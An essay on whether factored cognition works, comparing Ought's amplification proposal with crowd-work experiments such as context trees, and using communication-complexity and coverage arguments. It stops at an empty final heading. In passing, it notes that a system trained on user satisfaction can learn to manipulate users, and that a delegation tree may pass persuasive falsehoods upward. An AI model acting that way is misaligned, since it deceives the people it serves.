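# What crowd sensemaking shows about factored cognition: whether divided work needs someone who sees the whole

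## What is factored cognition, and why do crowd experiments bear on it?

Factored cognition is the proposal that many workers can do hard thinking together if each handles one small, mostly self-contained piece of the work and knows little about the rest. A standard statement of the idea is *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research non-profit that became interested in the subject through AI safety.

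Crowdsourcing researchers studied a similar problem, mostly for other reasons. From about 2011 they paid strangers on the internet to summarise stories, sort texts, write articles and solve mysteries from fragments, with each person working briefly on a small part. Those experiments are also evidence about factored cognition.

### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought starts from what one person can do in 15 minutes at a computer. They can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations. They probably cannot answer a question about supersymmetry if they have never studied that field of physics, because 15 minutes is too short to learn it. Ought then supposes that the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as capable and motivated as the original and also has 15 minutes to work, but the copies run so fast that their answers come back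 at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next step, each copy also has 100 copies to delegate to, and so on.

The numbers grow quickly. With *d* levels of delegation the tree holds 1 + 100 + 100² + … + 100^*d* people, which comes to (100^(*d*+1) − 1)/99. If everyone uses their full 15 minutes, and a working year has 2,000 hours, the totals are these:

| Levels of delegation | People in the tree | Combined thinking time |
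|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 101 | about 25 hours |
| 2 | 10,101 | a little over one working year |
| 3 | 1,010,101 | about 126 working years |
| 4 | 101,010,101 | about 12,600 working years |

These totals somewhat overstate what the scheme could do. A person who used 100 assistants in 15 minutes would have nine seconds to write each question and read its answer, with no time left to think. Ten subquestions at a minute each, with five minutes left for thought, seems more realistic. The tree then needs six levels instead of three to pass a million people. Anything that someone at the bottom notices reaches the top only if six successive write-ups include it. The person at the top gives the final answer after reading ten short replies, and nobody in the tree has read everything.

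### From short tasks to a trained system

Ought wanted to teach machines to deliberate, and for that it needed examples a model could learn from. A week of expert thought supplies very few, and most of the reasoning between the question and the answer goes unrecorded. A short task with a narrow context leaves a much better record, which includes nearly everything the worker had to go on. A model can learn from that record to imitate the worker, and another person can check the step. The designers can then run the model many times in place of people. Ought described breaking deliberation into many such tasks as the only concrete way it knew to get the data.

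*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. The method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply a reliable training signal, such as designing a transit system. One person cannot judge the design well, and its real effects take years to appear. Training on a more convenient measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, can lead the system to manipulate users.

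The method involves a human expert, H, and a model, X. The authors write Amplify^H(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. Training runs as a loop:

1. H receives a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the reply, puts another, and after a fixed number of these gives a final answer.
2. A second model studies the transcripts and learns to predict what H would ask and conclude, so that H need not sit through every case.
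3. The second model and X together answer a large number of fresh questions.
4. X trains on those final answers until it can produce them directly, without the intermediate steps.

At first, X replies at random and H does all the work. X then learns to answer simple questions, so H can split slightly harder questions into simple ones, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. Each round in effect adds a level to Ought's tree without anyone staffing it. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, X ends up approximating the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

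They tried the method on five toy problems. One used a fixed rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and asked where a given item ends up after the rule is applied dozens of times. The question of where an item lands after 40 applications splits into two: where it lands after 20, and where the resulting item lands after 20 more. Each half is split again until only single look-ups remain. A model trained this way learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the problem, while ordinary training used tens of millions of worked answers.

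Nobody needed an overview for the 64 items because the right way to split the question is the same whatever the rule is, and each partial answer is complete in itself. In these experiments, a hand-written program also did the splitting in place of the human. According to the paper, the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

Christiano and colleagues consider one such task, identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. They grant that answering the question requires understanding the entire document, but hope that *splitting* it may not. H could look at small parts as needed and break the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the text, down to isolated facts. This is a much stronger assumption than it looks, because whoever divides the question has to choose good subquestions about pages they have not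 read.

The paper also cites human organisations, which often outperform individuals by a wide margin. This is some evidence that coordination helps, but weaker evidence that it helps people who lack the big picture, since most successful organisations employ somebody whose job is to know how the parts fit together, and they let everyone else talk to each other.

### Whether it works and whether it is safe

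The case for factored cognition includes a claim about capability and a claim about safety. The capability claim is that a group of workers who each handle a narrow part can do the whole task, perhaps as well as one able person with a lot of time. The safety claim is that the group, and any model that learns from it, stays trustworthy as the group grows.

Either could hold without the other. A tree of workers might solve hard problems and still pass a persuasive falsehood upwards, because answers that convince each reader travel further. Another tree might be honest but too weak to be useful. Crowd experiments bear on capability, because researchers measured outcomes such as the quality of an article or whether a group solved the mystery. We can infer very little from those measurements about how a large assembly of AI systems would behave under pressure.

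The training method needs only a small advantage from teamwork in any single round. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten agents together do 10% better than one, the difference is still a useful training signal, even though ten agents use ten times as much compute. But the advantage has to reappear in every round. If, for some kinds of question, a team in which no one sees the whole problem does no better than its best member, training on those questions stalls, and further levels of delegation do not help.

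The finished model does not have to think in pieces, which favours the proposal. According to the proposal, dividing an interesting problem can be "much less efficient than considering the problem holistically", but X may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This answers the worry about efficiency fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the worry about quality, because X learns from the answers that the divided process produced. If those answers regularly miss a connection between page 12 and page 80, X's training examples will lack it too.

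### Crowd work and sensemaking

*The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) defines crowd work as paid work that people in scattered places do online for a requester, who may be an individual or an organisation. Some of it takes months and demands expertise. The part that resembles factored cognition is at the other extreme, on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers can pick up microtasks. A microtask is a short job, sometimes of only a few seconds, that a worker can do without knowing anything about the larger job it belongs to. A typical example is saying whether a photograph contains a dog.

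Kittur and colleagues proposed treating such a market as a large distributed computer in which each worker is like a processor. Ought's fast copies of one person are an idealised version of the same idea. The real workers were less dependable. Kittur and colleagues cite reports that Mechanical Turk paid about $2 an hour on average, and they say that possibly 30% or more of submissions were poor. They blame this partly on workers who put in minimal effort or lacked expertise, and partly on requesters who wrote unclear instructions.

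Most crowd work at that time consisted of small, independent and identical tasks, and a requester could pool the answers by majority vote. An article can't be written that way, because someone has to settle its structure before others can write the sections, and the sections have to agree with one another. Kittur and colleagues argued that such complex work needs workflows that split the job, manage the dependencies between parts and combine the results. They judged the workflows of 2013 "still quite brittle".

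These dependencies are especially common in sensemaking, which means turning scattered material into an organised account. A detective does this with a box of witness statements, and so does someone who reads thirty web pages before choosing a camera. The work consists of finding relevant material, extracting it, grouping it, comparing the groups and reaching a conclusion. It is a demanding test for divided work because the importance of one passage often depends on another. For example, a remark about a rented van may seem irrelevant until another statement places a van at the scene.

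*Dropping the Baton* (2019) examined the errors in a pipeline that linked several steps done by crowd workers and was meant to solve a whole mystery "without expert intervention". In earlier work, crowds using this type of pipeline had solved simple and moderate mysteries but struggled with harder ones.

### Nearly the same proposition

The two research programmes even use similar wording. Ought asks whether small contributions can solve difficult problems when they come from "individual agents who don't know the big picture". *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) describes a crowd system that produced articles on questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). The system was meant to build a big-picture view from individuals "each of whom sees only a part of the whole". Its designers saw dependence on a few people who maintain the big picture as the bottleneck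 in existing systems, including Wikipedia, and wanted to remove it. Ought wanted training data and the crowd researchers wanted good work from a flexible workforce, but both were testing nearly the same proposition, that workers can produce a coherent result when none of them sees the whole.

Crowd work differs from factored cognition, and some of the differences affect how far the crowd results apply to it. Crowd systems have few layers. A typical one has a handful of stages in a fixed order, while Ought imagines delegation that continues as far as the problem requires. Kittur and colleagues described a "layered tree" of worker-leaders, requesters and algorithms, but as a direction for future research.

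The direction of the work usually differs as well. Crowd sensemaking mostly runs bottom-up, with workers digesting pieces of the material and passing their results up for others to group and combine. Factored cognition runs top-down, with someone splitting a question into subquestions, handing them down, and combining the answers. A bottom-up worker who reads about the rented van has no question that would give them a reason to keep it. A worker in a top-down tree does have a question, and whoever wrote it can include some background, which helps. But that person has to suspect that vans matter before they can ask about one. So a failure in a bottom-up crowd does not automatically carry over to a tree of questions, though a tree can miss the same kind of detail if nobody thinks to ask about it.

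Ought's thought experiment assumes copies of a capable and motivated person, while crowd researchers used strangers paid piece rates. Christiano and colleagues list several reasons why copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than a human team. The copies need not be efficient, they can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers to protect or office politics to manage. These are fair points about efficiency and motive, but none of these advantages gives a worker information it lacks.

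Ought also tested factored cognition with people from AI research organisations, who discussed their strategies as they went. In one series they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, mostly in turns of 90 seconds. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought was somewhat reluctant to draw conclusions so early, but concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". In a separate relay experiment on programming puzzles, the participants' skill varied so much that Ought found it hard to tell whether dividing the work had caused the failures.

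The same difficulty applies to the crowd literature. When a divided group misses the answer, the cause may be that its members were poorly paid, had no practice and used an unfinished interface. In that case, better workers and tools would fix the problem, and a tree of capable AI models might never have it. But the cause may instead be the division of the work. A careful, well-paid expert would then have failed too, because the fact they needed was in someone else's part and nobody was in a position to know that they needed it. The missing overview would then be a limit on divided thought in general, rather than a defect of these particular experiments.

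## When does a part of a job require knowledge of the whole?

When people say a crowd failed because nobody had an overview, "overview" can mean several things. Suppose a crowd has to solve a murder from fifteen witness statements. In the simplest arrangement, one worker reads all fifteen. This isn't divided work, but it gives researchers a baseline to compare a crowd with.

Alternatively, each worker reads a few of the statements along with a shared overview, such as a one-page summary of the case or a list of the people in it. Nobody reads everything, but everyone has a rough idea of where their statements fit. Context trees, a crowd method for summarising long material, work this way.

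Alternatively, only a coordinator reads everything and gives small jobs to people who know nothing else about the case, as a detective inspector might send a constable to check one alibi.

There may also be no person, document or program with an account of the whole case. Each worker reads a slice and passes on a result. Ought's tree is close to this, although the person at the top knows the main question and reads a few short replies.

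"Someone must hold the whole" can mean different things. If it means that one person has to read everything, factored cognition cannot do the task, and the only remedy is a worker who can take in more. If it means that workers need a shared overview, factored cognition needs only a small change. Workers might be able to write the overview piece by piece, but it is a short text, and the question is whether it can contain what each of them needs. If it means that the work needs a coordinator, that is a bigger problem for Ought than for an employer, who still gets most of the labour done by other people. Ought wants to answer questions that are too large for any one person, so it gains little if one person has to read all the material before the work can start. If a crowd solves the murder when nothing represents the whole, solving that murder requires none of these things.

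If an experiment finds that a crowd does worse than one well-informed reader, the comparison can't show whether each worker needed all fifteen statements or whether a one-page summary would have been enough.

### How short can a summary be?

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science that Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, gives an exact answer to a simplified version of this problem. One worker has a text, *x*, and writes a summary of it. A second worker has to work out an answer, *f(x, y)*, from the summary and some other information, *y*, such as a question or another text. The first worker does not know *y* when writing the summary.

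For each possible text, imagine a list of the right answers for every *y* that might come up. If two texts have the same list, the summary doesn't need to distinguish them. Let *N* be the number of different lists, or in other words the number of distinct ways in which *x* can affect the answer as *y* varies. Then:

shortest summary that always allows an exact answer = log₂ *N* bits, rounded up

*New lower bounds for CDS and f-routing* (Hasegawa and Mataraarachchi, 2026) gives a short proof and uses the result for a problem in cryptography. Suppose two texts have different lists but the first worker gives them the same summary. The right answers then differ for at least one *y*. The second worker has the same summary and the same *y* in both cases, so gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the texts. The workers therefore need at least *N* different summaries, and *k* bits allow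 only 2^*k*. *N* summaries are also enough, because the first worker can number the lists and send the number of the text's list. The paper deals with yes-or-no answers, but the argument works for any kind of answer.

Now take a document that states 20 yes-or-no facts, one of which will matter. If the first worker doesn't know which one, every combination of facts produces a different list, so *N* is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and the summary needs 20 bits. The worker cannot safely leave out any of the facts, even though the final answer is a single bit.

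If the second worker asks first, the workers need to send far fewer bits. Naming one fact out of 20 takes 5 bits, since 4 bits can distinguish only 16 possibilities, and the reply takes 1 bit. The exchange therefore takes 6 bits instead of 20. The saving grows with the number of facts. For a million facts, the question takes 20 bits and the reply takes 1, instead of a million bits.

This is an argument for the top-down division that Ought proposes. But to ask for fact 13, the second worker has to know that fact 13 is the one that matters, and both workers need the same numbered list of facts, which is already a small shared overview. Without that list, the second worker could ask for all twenty facts, which takes 20 bits again, or ask something vague, such as whether the witness mentioned anything odd. With a vague question, the first worker has to judge what is relevant without knowing what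 would make it relevant, as with the rented van.

How long the summary must be depends on what the second worker will ask, not only on the document's length. Suppose the second worker only asks whether at least k of the 20 facts are true, for some number k. The first worker then only needs to pass on how many facts are true. There are 21 possible counts, so 5 bits are enough, even if the first worker doesn't know which k the second will ask about.

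A worker who has a rough idea of the question can also do well on average. Suppose five of the 20 facts account for 90% of the questions. With a summary of just those five, a reader can answer that 90% correctly and get half of the rest by guessing, for 95% overall. So the global context a worker needs may include information about the goal as well as the other documents.

### When a few mistakes are acceptable

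Tolerating some errors doesn't allow a much shorter summary when the reader has to pick out one fact from many. In the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, Roughgarden (2015) goes through a proof that covers, for example, a 30-bit summary of a document with 300 random yes-or-no facts. Each summary commits the reader to one list of 300 answers, so there are at most 2³⁰ such lists for 2³⁰⁰ possible documents. With so few lists, even the closest one is wrong about at least a quarter of the facts for at least half of the documents. When the question is also random, the reader is therefore wrong at least one time in eight.

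Other questions require very little communication if a small chance of error is acceptable. To be certain that their texts are identical, two workers need to exchange the equivalent of a full text. If they share a source of random numbers, they can instead pick the same random half of the positions in their texts and compare whether the number of ones there is odd or even. If the texts differ, each check reveals the difference half of the time. Ten checks have a less than one in a thousand chance of missing it, and they require sending only ten bits, however long the texts are.

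Roughgarden's notes also cover a situation like a relay of crowd workers, in which a reader goes through a long stream of items once and can keep only limited notes. Very short notes are enough to estimate how many different names appear. But finding how often the most frequent name appears, even to within 20%, may require notes that grow in proportion to the material. The hard cases are those in which no name appears more than twice and the reader has to find out whether any name appears twice. If one name dominates, short notes are enough to find it. A relay with short notes could therefore be quite good at reporting the main theme of some documents but miss a coincidence between two passing mentions, and mysteries often depend on such coincidences.

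Asking first doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose two detectives each have a list of suspects and want to know whether anyone is on both. Even if they both know the question and can talk for as long as they like, in the worst case they have to exchange an amount of information proportional to the number of possible names, because neither knows which name to ask about.

These results bound how much information two workers must exchange, which is a narrower question than what a large tree of workers can do. The detectives could split their lists alphabetically among many assistants, each of whom compares both lists for one letter. Together the assistants still handle a lot of information, but none of them has to handle much of it. This works because everyone knows in advance that the match will be on a name.

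The formula is also unsuitable for grading real crowd experiments, because one sentence can easily record 20 yes-or-no answers, and nobody can count all the ways a witness statement might turn out to matter. The mathematics does establish that the need for context depends on the question and can differ enormously between two questions about the same documents.

### Clues that someone must see together

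In the 20-fact example, the answer depends on one fact. A murder case may depend on two facts in different statements, neither of which means much without the other. The fifteen statements form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If five workers each read three different statements, each worker sees three pairs, and the group sees 15 of the 105. If every pair is equally likely to be the decisive one, the chance that some worker reads both statements in it is one in seven. More careful workers would make better use of the pairs they see, but this chance would stay the same.

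Each slice of three documents covers three pairs, so the group needs at least 35 slices to cover all 105 pairs. Thirty-five are also enough, which follows from a puzzle that Thomas Kirkman published in 1850. He asked how fifteen schoolgirls could walk in rows of three on seven days so that no two shared a row twice. A solution has five rows a day, or 35 in total, and every pair of girls walks together exactly once. If the girls are documents and the rows are workers, each document goes to seven workers.

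Programmers who spread a computation over many machines have a similar problem. *Vision Paper* (2012) analyses map-reduce, a method in which a program distributes the inputs among machines and each machine works on what it receives. No machine may receive more than a fixed number of inputs, and all the inputs that affect a given output must reach the same machine. An input may therefore have to go to several machines, and the average number of machines that receive each input is called the replication rate. *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation* (2012) proves lower bounds on this rate for several well-known problems, such as finding every group of three members of a network who are all linked to each other. In each case, the lower bound rises as the limit on inputs per machine falls.

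If every pair of documents must be compared, smaller slices require more workers to read each document. Each of *n* documents must be compared with *n* − 1 others. A worker with a slice of *q* documents can compare each one with *q* − 1 others, so at least (*n* − 1)/(*q* − 1) workers must read each document. With fifteen documents, the minimum is seven workers per document for slices of three, two for slices of eight, and one for a slice of fifteen. With a hundred documents and slices of three, the minimum is 50.

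Connecting three clues is much harder than connecting two. Fifteen documents contain 455 groups of three, and the five separate slices cover only five of them. Each slice of three documents contains exactly one such group, so, unlike with pairs, no arrangement can cover every group with fewer than 455 slices.

These figures assume, as *Vision Paper* does, that whoever hands out the documents doesn't read them. If a coordinator can put every statement that mentions a vehicle into one slice, a single worker may see both halves of the van clue. A shared list of categories might achieve this without a coordinator. But someone has to choose the categories, and "vehicles" is a good choice only if vehicles turn out to matter.

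Workers can also connect two clues through summaries, without any of them reading both statements in full. If one worker writes down the rental and another writes down the van at the scene, a third can connect them. The pair calculation therefore applies most directly when a clue seems important only alongside the other, which is also when a summary is most likely to leave it out.

Another problem with full coverage is that workers will find connections that don't exist. If they wrongly report a meaningful link in 5% of pairs, 105 pairs produce about five false leads alongside the real one. Somebody may need to know a good deal about the rest of the case to tell which lead is real.

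One study of a terrorist plot varied the size of the slice by giving crowd workers 1, 3 or 15 documents. Differences between those conditions may not be due to coverage, because larger slices also mean more reading and fewer hand-offs.

### Rival explanations of a failed experiment

When a group fails at a divided task, at least four explanations are plausible. The workers may have lacked skill or care. The interface or the hand-offs may have lost information the workers had found. The requester may have divided the work badly, for example by asking for summaries before anyone knew the question, or by separating documents that belonged together. Or the task may need someone to see the whole, however well the requester divides it.

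Researchers can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the result expected if only one explanation applied.

| Cause of the failure | More skilled workers | Better format and hand-offs | Question first, or documents regrouped | Broader view for each worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled or careless workers | Large gain | Small gain, from clearer instructions | Little change | Little change, or a loss because there is more to read |
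| Poor interface or hand-offs | Small gain | Large gain | Little change, unless it removes hand-offs | Some gain, because there are fewer hand-offs |
| Wrong division | Little change | Little change | Large gain, even with slices of the same size | Some gain, because large slices make bad grouping matter less |
| Intrinsic need for the whole | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large gain once the view includes everything that must be combined |

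The hardest explanations to tell apart are a wrong division of the work and an intrinsic need for the whole, because good workers with good tools fail in both cases. The best test is probably to regroup the documents while keeping the slices the same size. If the group now succeeds, its members did not need to see everything. But if the researchers used their knowledge of the solution to regroup the documents, they acted as the coordinator. The result then supports having one person who sees the whole while the workers don't, but it is little evidence about whether a group can find the right grouping for itself.

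Researchers can also compare how workers do with and without a shared one-page summary of the case, keeping the slices the same. A large gain from the summary would suggest that the workers needed less than the full text. A summary written by someone who has read everything introduces a coordinator, unlike one that other workers build from slices.

A gain from better workers doesn't rule out a need for knowledge of the whole either, because several causes can operate at once. Suppose that a correct answer requires five steps, that workers get each step right 80% of the time, and that the decisive pair of statements has a one-in-seven chance of reaching the same worker. If these chances are independent, the group succeeds about 5% of the time, or about 11% with workers who get each step right 95% of the time. The better workers still fail in nearly nine cases out of ten, but they would succeed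 77% of the time if the two statements always reached the same worker. A researcher who sees the success rate more than double might well blame the original workers and overlook how rarely the two statements reach the same person.

Skill is also hard to separate from context. An experienced detective who reads three of fifteen statements has a good idea of what the other twelve might contain, and so has a rough overview of the case. If experts succeed where ordinary crowd workers fail, it may be because they take more care or because they have background knowledge that the slices did not supply. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a task on which the experts know no more about the subject than the crowd does.

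### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

Factored cognition requires that some way of dividing a task works, and one success is enough to show this for a particular task. A failure rules out only one division, with one group of workers and one set of tools, so a better division might still exist.

In the comments under *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020), which introduces a series of LessWrong posts, Rohin Shah, the creator of the Alignment Newsletter, posted a draft summary of the series with his own opinion. Rafael Harth asked him about experiments with people, suggesting that Shah's view seemed compatible with iterated amplification working even if nobody could ever show people with limited time solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Shah agreed. He didn't expect a small number of people to manage this without additional tricks,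 and he didn't think Ought expected it either. In his reading, Ought had chosen experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than experiments whose failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a small group has a 10% chance of solving a very hard exercise if factored cognition works in general, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of factored cognition by 10. A failure multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which barely changes them.

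On an easier task the pattern can reverse. If the chances of success are 90% and 50%, a success multiplies the odds by only 1.8, while a failure divides them by 5. So Shah's answer is a good response to failures on extremely hard tasks, but not to every failure. Most tasks that researchers gave to crowds were much easier than the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook. If able workers with good tools repeatedly fail at such tasks, and succeed as soon as someone sees everything, that is substantial evidence against dividing those tasks among people who can't see the whole.

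Another reason Shah discounted small experiments was that he was thinking of trees with about 2¹⁰⁰ agents. He expected even a billion agents to reason very differently from one person, perhaps with something closer to brute force. Harth was more sceptical that a tree of people could find good ways to split up hard questions, because people improve their concepts and their ways of dividing a subject as they learn more about it.

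The pair calculation suggests that brute force would help with problems that require reading only a few documents together, but not with those that require many. If each of a billion workers examines one combination of documents, they can cover every pair among about 44,000 documents, or every group of three among about 1,800. If ten documents have to be read together, they can cover every group of ten among only about 40. With more documents than that, the tree has to pick out promising combinations, so someone again has to know what to look for.

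When divided work succeeds, an overview may still have come from a source the researchers did not intend. A requester who chooses the right categories in advance has done part of the coordinator's work. Workers may also know the subject from ordinary life. Anyone who has unclogged a bathroom drain has a fair idea of what an article about it should contain, even if the system shows them only one paragraph. Success on that article shows that the division worked for people who already had a rough overview, but it is weaker evidence that division would work on a murder case none of the workers has heard of.

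## How much accuracy do workers lose when they see only a part?

In Barbara D'Amato's short story *Hard Feelings*, two police officers find a man lying in a burning flat and leave him there. One officer remembers his skin as cold, which would mean he was already dead. The other remembers it as warm, so their superiors suspect them of abandoning a living man. The officer who felt warmth had just been handling snow, and the one who felt cold had just been touching a hot wall. The snow and the wall come up in separate scenes, and neither seems important until the end.

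In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) used this story to measure how well crowd workers can judge the importance of a passage without reading the rest. They cut the 4,193-word story into 29 pieces of about 145 words each, and a 104-minute film, *The Master Plan*, into 30 pieces. Workers rated the importance of each piece so that someone could later reduce the story or the film to its main scenes.

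### Summaries go up, ratings come down

A context tree has an upward phase and a downward phase. In the upward phase, four workers each read the same group of four pieces of the story and write a short summary of it. At the next level, a worker receives the summaries for three groups, votes for the best of the four for each group, and writes a new summary that covers all three groups. This continues until a single summary covers the whole story. Workers also pick the most representative original passage and send it up with their summary, so that workers higher in the tree see a little of the original text.

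On the way down, other workers use the summaries to rate importance. Each worker reads the summary of the whole story, then the summaries on the path down to one group. For each item in the group, the worker describes the most important event and rates its importance from 1 to 7. At the bottom of the tree, the items are the original passages.

Ratings from different groups are hard to compare. Some workers never go below 5, and people tend to overrate whatever they have just spent time on. A program therefore rescales each rating:

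rescaled rating = (rating ÷ that worker's highest rating in the group) × parent's rescaled rating

If the parent has a rescaled rating of 0.5 and a worker gives its three children 3, 3 and 6, the first two each get 3/6 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the third gets 6/6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The program then averages the results from four workers. A child can't be rated higher than its parent, so a thrilling scene in a minor subplot can't outrank the subplot.

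This rule also makes some mistakes permanent. If the workers who rated a subplot didn't realise that it contained the decisive clue, the worker who later reads the clue can't correct the rating. If they rated the subplot 0.3, the clue gets only 0.3 even when every worker puts it first in its group, and it ranks below any scene elsewhere that gets 0.35.

### How close the tree came to reading everything

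Verroios and Bernstein compared the tree with three other arrangements, all using workers from Mechanical Turk. Isolated workers each rated four consecutive pieces and knew nothing about the rest. Whole-view workers read the entire story or watched the entire film. Summary-only workers did the same job as the isolated workers but also had the tree's top summary.

The standard of comparison was a ranking by four freelancers with experience reviewing films and novels, who saw everything and put their top 15 pieces in order. They agreed fairly well: the average correlation between two freelancers' rankings was 0.743 for the story and 0.855 for the film, where 1 means an identical order.

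The main measure was precision, the share of a worker group's top six pieces that were also in the freelancers' top six. Picking six of 30 pieces at random gives 20% on average.

On the film, the tree was three to four times as precise as the isolated workers for selections of up to eight scenes, and one and a half to two times as precise for selections of nine to fifteen. Since precision can't exceed 100%, at most a third of the isolated workers' top eight scenes can have been correct, and guessing would give 27%. On the story, the tree's advantage over the isolated workers averaged about 50% for selections of fewer than 12 passages. For selections of more than seven passages, the tree was within five percentage points of the whole-view workers.

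For selections of six, Verroios and Bernstein found statistically significant differences in every comparison except the tree versus the whole view on the film and the tree versus the top summary alone on the story. So the whole-view workers did significantly better than the tree on the story, and the top summary alone was significantly better than nothing on both the film and the story.

These tests are less conclusive than they sound. Verroios and Bernstein collected ten ratings for each item and computed results for all 210 ways of choosing four of them. Any two choices share 1.6 ratings on average, so the results are far from independent. The resampling also left out the upward phase, because they expected another set of workers to write summaries of about the same quality. The tests therefore give some evidence about how much the results depended on who did the rating, but little about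 how the tree would do on another film. The lack of a significant difference on the film also doesn't prove that the tree was as good as watching it.

The most useful comparison for factored cognition is between the isolated workers and the summary-only workers. Both groups saw slices of the same size and answered the same question, so the summary was the only difference. The people who wrote it didn't have to read the whole story or watch the whole film. The comparison is good evidence that people with partial views can build an overview that helps others with partial views.

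More ratings also didn't help the isolated workers on the film. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of individual carelessness, so their problem was probably a lack of information. As Verroios and Bernstein added ratings, the tree's agreement with the freelancers rose faster than that of the isolated or whole-view workers, until it nearly matched that of the whole-view workers.

In a sample run on the story, the tree's top five passages and the freelancers' top five both included the scene with the snow, the scene with the hot wall and the final explanation. This is encouraging, but workers could have rated the two early scenes highly without noticing the snow or the wall, because one has a man running out of a flat with his hair on fire and the other has a baby screaming in a burning building. A story with a clue in a dull scene would be a better test.

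### Three times the work

The tree was also the most expensive arrangement the researchers tried on the crowd:

| Who did the rating | Film | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated workers | $60 | $22 |
| Whole-view workers | $80 | $40 |
| Context tree | $210 | $70 |
| Experienced freelancers | $160 | $80 |

For the film, it would have been cheaper to hire the four reviewers who set the standard.

The reason is that workers in a tree read every piece at least twice, once on the way up and once on the way down, and then do extra work on the upper levels. Suppose there are *n* pieces that take *T* minutes each, *r* workers handle each item, and each worker combines *b* items. Verroios and Bernstein estimate the total effort as:

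2*Trn* + 3*Tr*(*n* − 1)/(*b* − 1)

For 30 three-minute pieces, with *r* = 4, *b* = 3 and pay of $10 an hour, the tree costs $120 + $87 = $207. A single pass by four workers costs $60. When *b* is close to 4, the tree takes about three times the labour of a single pass, however long the material is. The tree is worth paying for if the material is too long for one person, or if someone needs the result before one person could finish reading.

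Neither condition held in the experiment, since most adults can read 4,193 words in about 20 minutes. The researchers needed material short enough for some workers to read in full as a comparison group, so their accuracy results come from cases where nobody would need a tree. With a novel a hundred times as long, the top summary would still have to be short enough for every worker to read, so it would presumably leave out far more.

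The requester also helped the tree by supplying a list of standard names for the main characters, which all workers had to use. Without it, one worker might write "Suze" and another "Figueroa", and a third would have to guess that they are the same person. The list is short, but someone has to know the whole story well enough to write it. In some mysteries, the solution is that two characters are the same person. Verroios and Bernstein hoped that software could eventually produce the list.

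They did try the method on one much larger problem, a puzzle of 462,400 words in a 680 × 680 grid. Hidden sequences of related words, such as "cloud, rain, sun, mist, snow", formed the shapes of letters and digits. Sequences among those letters and digits formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward phase, most of the racket and torso was missing, and the downward phase made them much clearer. Unlike the clues to a murder, though, the puzzle suits a tree unusually well, because its designers built it in layers and put most of the related words side by side.

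### When two items at a time are enough

On some tasks, workers lose almost no accuracy when they see only a part. Parent and Eskenazi (2010) asked workers to group the definitions of 50 English words by meaning (*Clustering dictionary definitions using Amazon Mechanical Turk*). For the verb "tape", for example, workers had to separate the definitions about recording from those about fastening things. In one version, a worker saw all the definitions of a word, about six on average, and sorted them into boxes. In the other, a worker saw two definitions and judged whether they had the same meaning, and a program combined five workers' answers for every possible pair.

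Workers who saw only pairs of definitions agreed with four experts almost as well as workers who saw all the definitions, although Parent and Eskenazi had expected the full view to give better results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, those who saw pairs scored 0.766 and those with the full view scored 0.776. The experts scored 0.772 against one another. Whether two definitions have the same meaning depends on very little besides the definitions themselves, and the workers covered every pair.

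Even this experiment used some global context. Before the main task, 13 workers looked at the complete list of definitions for each word and decided how many general meanings it contained. Both versions used the majority's number. Deciding how finely to divide the list is the part of the job that most obviously requires seeing the whole list, so the experiment shows only that pairs are enough once other people have made that decision. Pairs also cost more, at $52.50 against $7.50 for the other version, and the gap widens as the lists get longer.

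Workers with a narrow view did somewhat worse on a looser kind of grouping. In *Crowdlines*, Luther, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 153 workers to merge the topics of two introductory psychology courses, each with 25 topics. They randomly assigned workers to one of four interfaces and compared the results with the groupings of two psychologists. The score combines how many of a worker's matches the expert also made with how many of the expert's matches the worker found.

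| What the worker saw | Score against expert 1 | Score against expert 2 | Average minutes | Workers who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists, in any order | 0.46 | 0.48 | 19.8 | 63.4% |
| Both lists, in a fixed order | 0.41 | 0.44 | 21.6 | 50.0% |
| One topic from the first list, all of the second | 0.38 | 0.39 | 21.8 | 25.7% |
| One topic from each list | 0.39 | 0.39 | 26.6 | 16.3% |

The interfaces differ in how much freedom workers had as well as how much they could see. The fairest test of context compares the two middle rows, because both interfaces took workers through the first list in order. Hiding the rest of that list lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.39 against one expert and from 0.41 to 0.38 against the other. Only the first drop was statistically significant. Letting workers choose their own order made about as much difference as showing them the whole list. The tests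 appear to treat some 3,800 topic judgments as independent even though they came from 153 people, so small differences look more certain than they are.

The workers who saw one topic from each list had to judge all 625 combinations. They eventually saw every topic, but never all at once, and they had about two and a half seconds for each pair. Most of them gave up. The ones who finished were probably more patient than average, so 0.39 may overstate how well this design works. Tedium could account for much of the loss in accuracy.

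### Letting a program hold the categories

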